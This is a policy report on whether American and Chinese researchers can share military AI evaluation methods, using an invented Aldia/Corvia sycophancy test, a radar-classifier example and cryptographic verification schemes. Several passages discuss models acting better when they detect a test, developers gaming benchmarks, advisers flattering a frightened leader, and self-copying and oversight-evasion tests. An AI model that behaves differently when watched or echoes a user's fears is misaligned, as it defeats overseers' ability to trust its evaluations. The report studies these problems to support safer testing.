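Infrastructure covers shared computers and software. A computing cluster for safety research could also train a harmful model, so it has some of the highest risk ratings. General testing programs such as Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed, are much less sensitive.

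Sharing evaluation methods is rated riskier than sharing protocols, partly because testers often try to get the best possible performance out of a model. The techniques they use may also make the model more useful. For example, researchers found that telling models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. Tests of hacking or weapons knowledge can also require secret expertise. Bucknall and colleagues think that tests for false or biased content avoid most of these problems, and that writing test questions together is much safer than giving a rival access to a model.

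The gap between protocols and evaluations is therefore smaller than it appears from the ratings. A government that exchanged only an evaluation's definitions, failure categories and written procedures would be exchanging protocols. Most of the risk comes from the last five of the ten parts listed.

A low rating also doesn't mean that cooperation would achieve much. Bucknall and colleagues deliberately left the benefits for future work. A document that records only what everyone knows, as American and Chinese experts' 22 testing practices do, may change very little. All 22 authors on the Bucknall paper list Western institutions, and Chinese experts might disagree about what is safe to share.

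The largest omission for this report's purpose is that Bucknall and colleagues don't assess military AI, including weapons, warning systems and headquarters software. Their advice to avoid topics that involve national security secrets would exclude many of the systems that matter most here. Their four risks don't include the advantage a government gives up when its rival fixes an exploitable failure. They also describe the 2024 presidential statement as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which goes further than the statement's text.

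### A test with invented countries

Suppose American and Chinese researchers want to test whether an AI adviser gives in to a frightened leader. They invent two countries, Aldia and Corvia, and ask a language model to advise Aldia's president. Twelve Corvian warships have just left port. In one version, five short reports suggest an exercise. For instance, Corvia announced the dates a month ago, and the ships loaded no live ammunition. In the other, the reports suggest an attack.

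The president asks how likely an attack is and what he should do. He either gives no opinion, says he expects an attack or says he expects an exercise. The researchers state in the prompt that he has seen only the same five reports, because the model might otherwise reasonably treat his opinion as extra evidence. They run each of the six resulting versions 100 times. The table shows invented results for one model.

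| What the reports suggest | President gives no opinion | President expects an attack | President expects an exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exercise | 20% | 45% | 15% |
| An attack | 75% | 85% | 50% |

The president's opinion moves the model's estimate by 30 points when the reports suggest an exercise and by 35 when they suggest an attack, an average of 32.5. Changing the reports moves it by 55 points when he gives no opinion. His opinion therefore has about 60% as much influence as the evidence, although it contains no information. The researchers need both figures because a model that always answered 50% would be useless even though the president's opinion never changed its estimate.

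The same runs can test for escalation. Reviewers who don't know which version produced each answer count how often the model recommends firing first. When the reports suggest an exercise, the model might recommend this in 2% of answers if the president is neutral and 9% if he expects an attack. That difference would mean the president's expectation is making the model more aggressive.

Researchers in Beijing and Washington can test a shared evaluation method on models anyone can download, such as Qwen and Llama. If both teams get similar figures from the same model, they have evidence that the method works. Each military can then use it on its own software and keep the results secret.

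The two sides would exchange definitions, procedures, general software, fictional scenarios and a scoring rule. A Chinese reader would learn that the Americans worry about AI advisers that echo a leader's fear, but researchers have already published similar tests and PLA Daily has described the same worry. The exchange wouldn't reveal which model the Pentagon uses for a given task, what instructions it has or how often it echoes a leader's fear. The scenarios are the most likely source of a leak, because a planner might borrow details from a real war plan without thinking. The researchers could avoid this by basing the scenarios on published history.

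Even a good result would be only weak evidence of how a system would behave in a real headquarters. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticises general benchmarks as a poor substitute for finding out what a system does in use. The Aldia test is open to the same criticism, so each side would have to repeat the test on its complete system, and neither side could know whether the other had done so.

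### A test for one radar

Suppose the US Navy has a classifier that sorts a destroyer's radar echoes into missiles, decoys, aircraft and birds. A robustness test checks whether the classifier still works in heavy rain, under jamming and against decoys.

A useful test of an American radar's AI has to use echoes like those the radar will receive, so the test files would show which frequencies the radar uses and how finely it can distinguish objects. Recordings of Chinese missiles would also show how close American sensors had come to them. If 300 of the 500 test cases involve one kind of decoy, a Chinese engineer will guess that the AI has trouble with that decoy.

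Sharing the results would be worse, because an attacker would then know to use that decoy. Suppose the classifier recognises 98% of missiles in clear weather but only 60% when they arrive with the decoy. If an attacker fires ten missiles and the errors are independent, the chance that the classifier misses at least one is 18% in clear weather and more than 99% with the decoy.

The Navy couldn't solve this just by withholding the results. An attacker with the test data could train its own classifier, search for alterations that fool it, and try them on the American radar. Inputs that fool one model often fool another trained on similar examples. The attack might work less well at sea than in the laboratory, but the data would save the attacker a lot of guessing.

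Removing the secrets from such a test also removes most of its value. The Navy could replace the recordings with simulated echoes from imaginary missiles, but a classifier might pass that test and still miss a real missile. The Navy could still share advice, such as testing in realistic conditions and against an active enemy, but the 22 practices already include it. In the Aldia test, by contrast, a model can show the fault in almost any story, so the researchers can change every name and still find the fault.

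The test for shared harm gives another reason to keep the radar test secret. If China used it to improve its own ship defences, American missiles would be less likely to get through. The decision can be written as an extension of that test. Country A gains from sharing a method with country B if

r × (p × L − w × G) > w × X

As before, p × L is A's average yearly loss from a war that B's fault might start, and w × G is what A gains on average by exploiting the fault in a war that starts for other reasons. The new terms are r, the share of the fault that B repairs only because A shared the method, and X, what A loses in such a war because of what the method revealed about A's systems. The table again uses invented numbers, with r at 25% and w at 2%.

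| Fault | p × L | w × G | Gain from B's repair | X | Cost of exposure | A should |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's adviser is sycophantic | 10 | 4 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.1 | Share |
| Ship's radar misses missiles | 0.1 | 4 | −1.0 | 200 | 4 | Keep the test |
| Nuclear warning radar reports false attacks | 10 | 4 | 1.5 | 200 | 4 | Keep the test for now |

A would lose by sharing a test for the ship's radar even if the test revealed nothing, because A doesn't want B's fault repaired. A does want the fault in the nuclear warning radar repaired, but a detailed test would expose too much. Sharing that test would become worthwhile if technical means of hiding the details cut X from 200 to below 75. Letting the rival test the system itself would be even harder. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), if existing AI hardware has flaws that engineers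 can't repair, it could take years to guarantee that outsiders are testing the right model without learning its secrets.

### Helping a rival build better weapons

A test that detects a dangerous ability can also help developers strengthen it. They can train a model, score it, keep the changes that raise the score and repeat. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation, gives the example of a test that measures how well a model helps with cyberattacks. A rival could use that test to train a model to attack. China's researchers might work out the same methods eventually, but RAND argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up.

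This is a convincing reason not to share tests of hacking ability, but a much less convincing one for sycophancy tests. Their method is already public, and a high score means that a model resists pressure from its user, not that it can break into a network. Guest and Williams similarly would be more willing to share methods for detecting whether a model can evade human oversight than methods for measuring offensive abilities, since a rival has little use for AI it can't control. Even the oversight methods carry some risk, because tests of whether a model can copy itself to another computer may help people build more capable agents.

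China also has its own tests. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Shanghai AI Lab developed evaluations for extreme risks and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the results similar to his company's. Withholding the general idea behind such tests from China would therefore achieve little, though the details may still be worth protecting.

RAND also raises the problem of risk compensation. American officials decided against giving Pakistan nuclear locks partly because they feared Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness. If the PLA trusted its AI more, it might likewise use it in more dangerous settings. Repairs may add to this risk, whereas a test that a system fails should make its owner more cautious. A test that the system passes easily, however, may encourage the owner to rely on it. Rivals should therefore exchange difficult tests and avoid presenting a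 pass as proof of safety.

RAND suggests discussing less technical subjects instead, such as risk management and incident reporting. It points out that the United States could learn from China, whose three main AI regulations at the time all required some form of incident reporting. These subjects are safer to discuss, but neither military would learn from them whether its AI adviser flatters people.

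### Training on the test

Once a test is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident. A model might then score 98% on 200 published scenarios but only 70% on new ones. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* mentions that developers learn to game benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data.

A contractor selling software to a military has a reason to cheat on the tests, whereas a military testing its own software in private would only be deceiving itself. The buyer can protect itself by using the shared method to write its own scenarios and keeping them secret. The difference between scores on the public and secret scenarios, such as the 28 points in this example, would show roughly how much the model had memorised. Rivals therefore need to share the instructions for writing scenarios as well as a few examples.

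Training on the test might even be useful. If training a model on Aldia also makes it less sycophantic about real countries, its owner's rivals are safer. Bucknall and colleagues similarly argue that developers' efforts to raise their scores on safety tests in general could do some good.

### Steering a rival's attention

A government could share evaluation methods in bad faith. If American experts talked constantly about sycophancy, Chinese testers might spend their time on chatbots and neglect a radar fault that the Americans had already found. A government could also offer a test that it knew would miss certain faults, so that a faulty system passed.

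Chinese officials have some reason to be suspicious of AI talks with the United States. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, who said that talks show the United States where China is going with AI and what its "successes and failures" are. Without them, she said, the United States couldn't understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her argument might persuade a sceptical American senator to support talks, but a PLA officer could cite it as a reason not to attend.

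The best protection is for each side to propose tests, publish them for outsiders to criticise, and treat the other's tests as additions to its own. This would probably expose a crude trick, such as a scoring rule that ignores one kind of error. It wouldn't fully prevent steering, because a military with too few testers may still focus on whatever subject is under discussion. The Aldia test is at least easy to inspect, since a competent reader can go through all six versions in an hour.

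### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Suppose a model gives in to the president in 30% of ordinary conversations but in only 5% of the tests it detects, and that it detects 80% of tests. Researchers will measure a rate of 10%, a third of the true rate.

This is a serious problem for the Aldia test. Its invented countries make it safe to share, but a model can easily recognise it as a test because no real officer would ask about the Corvian navy. Each military could privately rewrite the scenarios in the style of its own messages, with real place names, and mix these scenarios with routine work. If the model gives in much more often in the realistic version, the military should distrust the shared version.

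The comparison is imperfect because real country names can change a model's advice for other reasons, as they did in the nuclear benchmark. Testers should therefore change the format before they change the names. Failures are also more informative than passes, since a model may pass only because it suspects a test. A model that flatters the president despite that suspicion clearly has the fault.

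### A modest exchange and its critics

MacCarthy and Schonander proposed a modest exchange in July 2026 in which specialists would share testing protocols, red-teaming methods and ways of reducing risks. The initial subjects are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and reliability failures, such as hallucinations and mistaken recommendations that could badly damage critical infrastructure. Each government would adopt tests for its own reasons, rather than in return for a concession. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel", a term they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment.

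This arrangement suits the Aldia test well. A government that wants a reliable adviser has reason to use the test whatever its rival does, so nobody has to check that the rival is keeping a promise. But MacCarthy and Schonander's list doesn't include military advisers as such. In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler argue that military AI is the most tractable subject, since both countries want to avoid unintended escalation while their companies compete for customers. They answer the complaint that any agreement would restrain the United States more than China by pointing out that Washington already has a policy on military AI, which its diplomats can promote without accepting new limits.

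Chris McGuire, who led work on AI policy towards China in the Biden White House, makes the most detailed sceptical case. Writing for CFR, he argues that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to obtain technology and close its gap with the United States, which he put at eight months. He thinks an agreement limiting AI would be impossible to verify, and that nuclear weapons are probably the only military field in which both countries would give up the advantages of AI. He would allow a narrow dialogue but combine it with tighter export controls, which he believes could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months.

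His point about verification matters much less for an exchange of methods than for a treaty, because sharing a test doesn't limit anyone's AI. His warning about technology is harder to answer. Specialists who meet regularly may reveal more in conversation than in their documents, and Chinese participants may ask for access to models once the talks begin. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, raised a similar concern in May, when he told Semafor that talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported talks.

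People who have negotiated with China also tend to expect less from talks with it than people in unofficial dialogues do. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial talks or AI safety work to rate 12 possible subjects. The former officials gave only two a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly everything. Kimmel found most of the 13 through professional contacts, so the survey can't show what officials in general think, and it included no Chinese officials. But it does suggest that a test like the one about Aldia would have a better chance of leading to productive talks if it were presented as a way to prevent a nuclear mistake rather than as a general study of chatbots.

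## Ways to share test results without exposing the system

Two militaries could both run the Aldia test without sharing their scores, but a government might want its rival to know that its software passed. If Chinese planners feared that an American AI adviser would mistake their naval exercise for an attack, they might put their own forces on alert. Evidence that the adviser had passed could calm them. The American government would have to decide how much of the result to disclose and how to convince the Chinese that it was true.

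### What a score gives away

A report that can take n different values reveals at most log₂(n) bits of information, so a single pass-or-fail result reveals at most one bit.

| What the owner reports | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail on the whole test | 1 bit |
| One score on a ten-level scale | 3.3 bits |
| The weakest of 20 conditions | 4.3 bits |
| How many of 20 conditions the system passed | 4.4 bits |
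| Pass or fail on each of 20 conditions | 20 bits |
| A ten-level score on each of 20 conditions | 66 bits |

These are upper limits. If the rival already thinks a pass is 95% likely, it learns only about 0.3 bits on average from a pass or fail result.

The number of bits a result reveals also doesn't measure how much harm it could do. The number of conditions passed and the name of the weakest condition carry almost the same amount of information, but only the name would help an attacker choose which decoy to load. Scores on all 20 conditions would show him where else the system is weak.

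Even pass-or-fail results can reveal a lot about a system if the rival can keep requesting tests. By choosing a new pass mark each time, it could find any whole-number score from 0 to 99 in seven tests. It could also propose a test with only one type of decoy, so that a fail would show that the system is vulnerable to that decoy. The two sides would therefore need to fix the questions and the pass mark in advance, mix many conditions in one test, and limit how often they run it.

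### Home tests and neutral testers

The simplest arrangement is for each side to run the agreed test at home and announce only whether its system passed. This requires nothing beyond the test itself, but the rival has to take the owner's word for everything. For a shared-harm failure, the owner has good reason to run the test honestly because the fault would hurt it too, but it has much less reason to announce that its system failed.

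The owner can also mislead its rival without lying, by testing many versions of a system and reporting only the best result. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that one AI developer tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking and published the best result. If each of 27 versions had a 10% chance of passing a test by luck, at least one would pass 94% of the time.

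A neutral tester could prevent this. The owner would give the tester a copy of the model, and the tester would run secret questions on it, announce a pass or fail, and delete the copy. Both sides would have to trust the tester's honesty and computer security. The test would take little computing, but the owner would have to hand over the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that more and more people see protecting their weights as a matter of national security. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights just to keep a test secret. A military is even less likely to hand over its weights.

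The owner could instead keep the model and let the tester send questions over a network, but then the owner would see the questions and could train the model on them.

### A sealed computer

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in its memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. It can hide the model from the tester and the questions from the model's owner at the same time. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

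1. One side starts an enclave with software that both have agreed on.
2. The chip computes a hash of that software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. It signs the hash with a secret key that comes from numbers the manufacturer burned into the chip.
3. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.
4. The owner sends in the encrypted model, and the tester sends in the encrypted questions.
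5. Each side approves the code that the other wants to run. It may hide parts of its own code, but the hidden parts can use only approved functions that can't send data out.
6. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

Google DeepMind tried this with one of its smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and announced the pilot in August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, tested the model with unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it for harmful content specific to Singapore. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software coordinating the tests, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither tester saw the weights and that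 Google DeepMind didn't see the prompts or the answers.

Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%, though they took that figure from a 2023 article by the chip maker Nvidia. An earlier prototype without graphics chips, described in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), cost $5.80 to process 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), compared with 12 cents on an ordinary graphics chip.

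The steps that people carry out now take longer than the computing. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 rehearsal by OpenMined, Anthropic and the British AI institute, using an old public model and five rows of public data. It took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, of which moving the data and running the test took only 71 seconds. Model size is also a limit. The Gemini pilot used a single Nvidia H100 chip, and the researchers have yet to try the method with many chips working together, as the largest models require.

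Both sides have to trust that the chip's manufacturer and the company that runs the computer won't conspire against them. In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the computer and provided the service that checked the chip's signature. Some of the code was closed to inspection. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement, but the PLA surely wouldn't accept the same from the Pentagon.

Three American companies, Nvidia, Intel and AMD, make the main chips with these features. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that each party can decide which result to believe. Using both an American and a Chinese chip would make the result more credible to both countries, but the secrets would be less safe, because a flaw in either chip could expose them. The country hosting the computer could also attack the chip physically, and noze's *Cryptographic proofs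 over inference* notes that Nvidia's stated protection for the H100 doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks.

The nuclear radar test was too revealing to share, but an enclave might still help by allowing a Chinese classifier to be tested on American recordings while keeping them hidden. In the earlier example, sharing became worthwhile once the harm from exposure, X, fell below 75. But engineers who learned only that their classifier had failed wouldn't know what to repair. If the test led them to repair only 5% of the fault instead of 25%, X would have to be below 15.

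### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic commitment is like a sealed envelope. The owner computes a hash of its model together with a random number and publishes only the hash. The hash doesn't reveal the model, but if the owner later produces a different model, the hash won't match. The rival has to trust only the mathematics of the hash, and computing it takes very little computing power. If the owner commits before it sees the test questions, it can't try several versions of the model on them and submit the best one.

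A commitment by itself shows nothing about the model's score. The owner could also commit to every intermediate number in a test run and let the rival check a random sample. If a tenth of the numbers were wrong, 44 random checks would find at least one error 99% of the time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to a run of Llama-2-7B, a small language model, took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older system. But the method's checks reveal some of the model's weights, so a military would give away part of its system every time it used them.

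A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To prove a score, the owner would commit to its model and turn the whole test run into equations, such as "this output equals the product of these two inputs". It would encode the equations as polynomials that match if every equation holds, and the rival would check them at a random point. For example, two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, so if the rival chooses from 10¹⁸ points, a false proof would pass about once in a trillion attempts. The owner would add random values to hide the numbers from the test run.

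Proofs of this kind now work for large models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a developer commit to a model and prove that a reply came from it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that FlashProve handles a model with about 400 billion weights on one H100, at about 111 tokens a second. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as a standard system takes to read the same text. In June 2025, Schnabl and colleagues rejected such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than ordinary use.

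The Aldia test has six versions with 100 runs each. If each prompt is about 1,000 tokens long and the model answers with one word, FlashProve would need about an hour and a half on one H100 to prove all 600 runs, and the proofs would take up about 11 gigabytes. By default, FlashProve checks only the model's most likely next token, so 100 identical runs would all give the same answer, and the researchers would need 100 different wordings of each version.

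Cost is therefore no longer the main obstacle to testing an adviser this way, but others remain. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes proofs of a model's answers from proofs of its test results. FlashProve and Sable prove answers, which the rival can read. If the rival read all 600 answers to the Aldia test, it could work out the score for each version, which is much more than a pass or fail result. To reveal only a pass, the proof would have to hide the answers and also show that they were marked correctly. The owner also has to see the questions to run the test, so the rival can't keep them secret as it could with an enclave.

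Another obstacle is that both systems prove things about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of one model chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of cases. Unless the military fields that version, the proof is about a slightly different model. Sable also isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. Song adds that if a system sometimes can't produce a proof, the failure can reveal something about the hidden calculation.

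| Method | What the rival must trust | Can the questions stay hidden from the model's owner? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test at home | The owner's word | No | Running the test |
| Neutral tester | The tester's honesty and security | Yes, if the tester holds the model | Handing over the model |
| Secure enclave | The chip maker, the computer's operator and any code it can't inspect | Yes | Under 5% more computing, plus staff time |
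| Commitment | The hash function | Yes, until the test starts | Milliseconds, but it proves no score |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the programs that carry it out | No | 71 to 93 times the normal reading time |

### Who has taken part so far

Governments have tested AI models together, but only with friendly governments. The main group is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (UK AISI, 2026). China and Russia are not members.

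One of the network's joint exercises tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which can plan and use tools, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants in the third exercise, every network member except the United States. The published participant lists for both exercises include safety institutes and civilian government offices but no armed forces.

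The enclave pilots also involved no military and no pair of rivals. The closest thing to a comparison between rivals is still the similarity Jack Clark saw between Shanghai AI Lab's results and Anthropic's. This suggests that American and Chinese researchers can reach similar conclusions independently. But the two organisations weren't running a joint test, neither had to prove anything about a hidden system, and they were studying extreme risks from general-purpose models.

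### A yes or no from a nuclear warhead

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. Radiation from a warhead can show that it is real, but detailed measurements can also reveal its design. An information barrier is equipment that takes the measurements, compares them with agreed limits and shows only a green or red light. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated one to Russian officials on a classified plutonium component. It checked, for example, whether the mass of plutonium was above a threshold, without displaying the mass. Britain and Norway later built a barrier together, although Norway has no nuclear weapons. Rivals have not demonstrated this kind of test to each other with AI, as they have with nuclear weapons. However, no treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm that a warhead is real.

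In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof. Inspectors would fire neutrons through a warhead at a set of detectors. Suppose a real warhead would let 300 neutrons reach one detector. The owner secretly loads that detector with 700 counts beforehand, so the total comes to 1,000. The owner loads every other detector to reach 1,000 too, so the inspectors see no pattern. If a fake lets 400 neutrons reach the first detector, its total is 1,100.

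The owner might load the detectors so that a fake warhead passes. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the warhead being tested and which to use on one they already know is real. A cheating owner has a 50% chance of being caught each time, so its chance of getting through ten rounds undetected is about 1 in 1,000.

Both sides also have to trust the equipment. The owner worries that it will leak secrets, and the inspectors worry that it will show a green light whatever it measures. Designers have therefore kept it simple. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Glaser described a barrier built around a 1970s processor with only a few thousand transistors. They chose the chip because it was too old for anyone to have tampered with it for this purpose. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, far too many for inspectors to check one by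 one. Software is also much easier to replace after an inspection than a warhead in a sealed container.

### The tested model and the one in use

Even a perfect proof that a particular model passed a particular test wouldn't show that a headquarters uses that model. Schnabl and colleagues try to address this by running the model in an enclave after the test as well. The enclave won't start unless the model's hash matches that of the tested model, and it attaches a signed record to every reply. They suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records after an accident to prove which model had been driving.

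A military is unlikely to send its rival live records, which would show when and how often its officers used the system. It could instead publish a hash of each record as a commitment, then reveal only the relevant record after an incident. This would help a government that says its software made a mistake, as in the role-play where one country's weapon killed the other's pilot. However, a matching hash can't rule out a second system that the military never records.

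The fielded system can also differ from the tested one for innocent reasons. Song lists ways a company could secretly save money, such as storing the weights less precisely, shortening the text the model reads or changing its hidden instructions. A navy might do the same openly on a warship with little computing power. In Schnabl and colleagues' experiment, a compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9% for the full version, partly because of the compression. Developers also update models after release, as Singer (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, and each update would need a new test.

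None of these methods shows how people use the system. An AI adviser may pass the Aldia test and still mislead an officer who gives it only the reports that support his view. The officer may also approve its recommendations without reading them. To learn about these problems, a rival would have to see how officers train and work, which most militaries would be at least as reluctant to reveal as the software.
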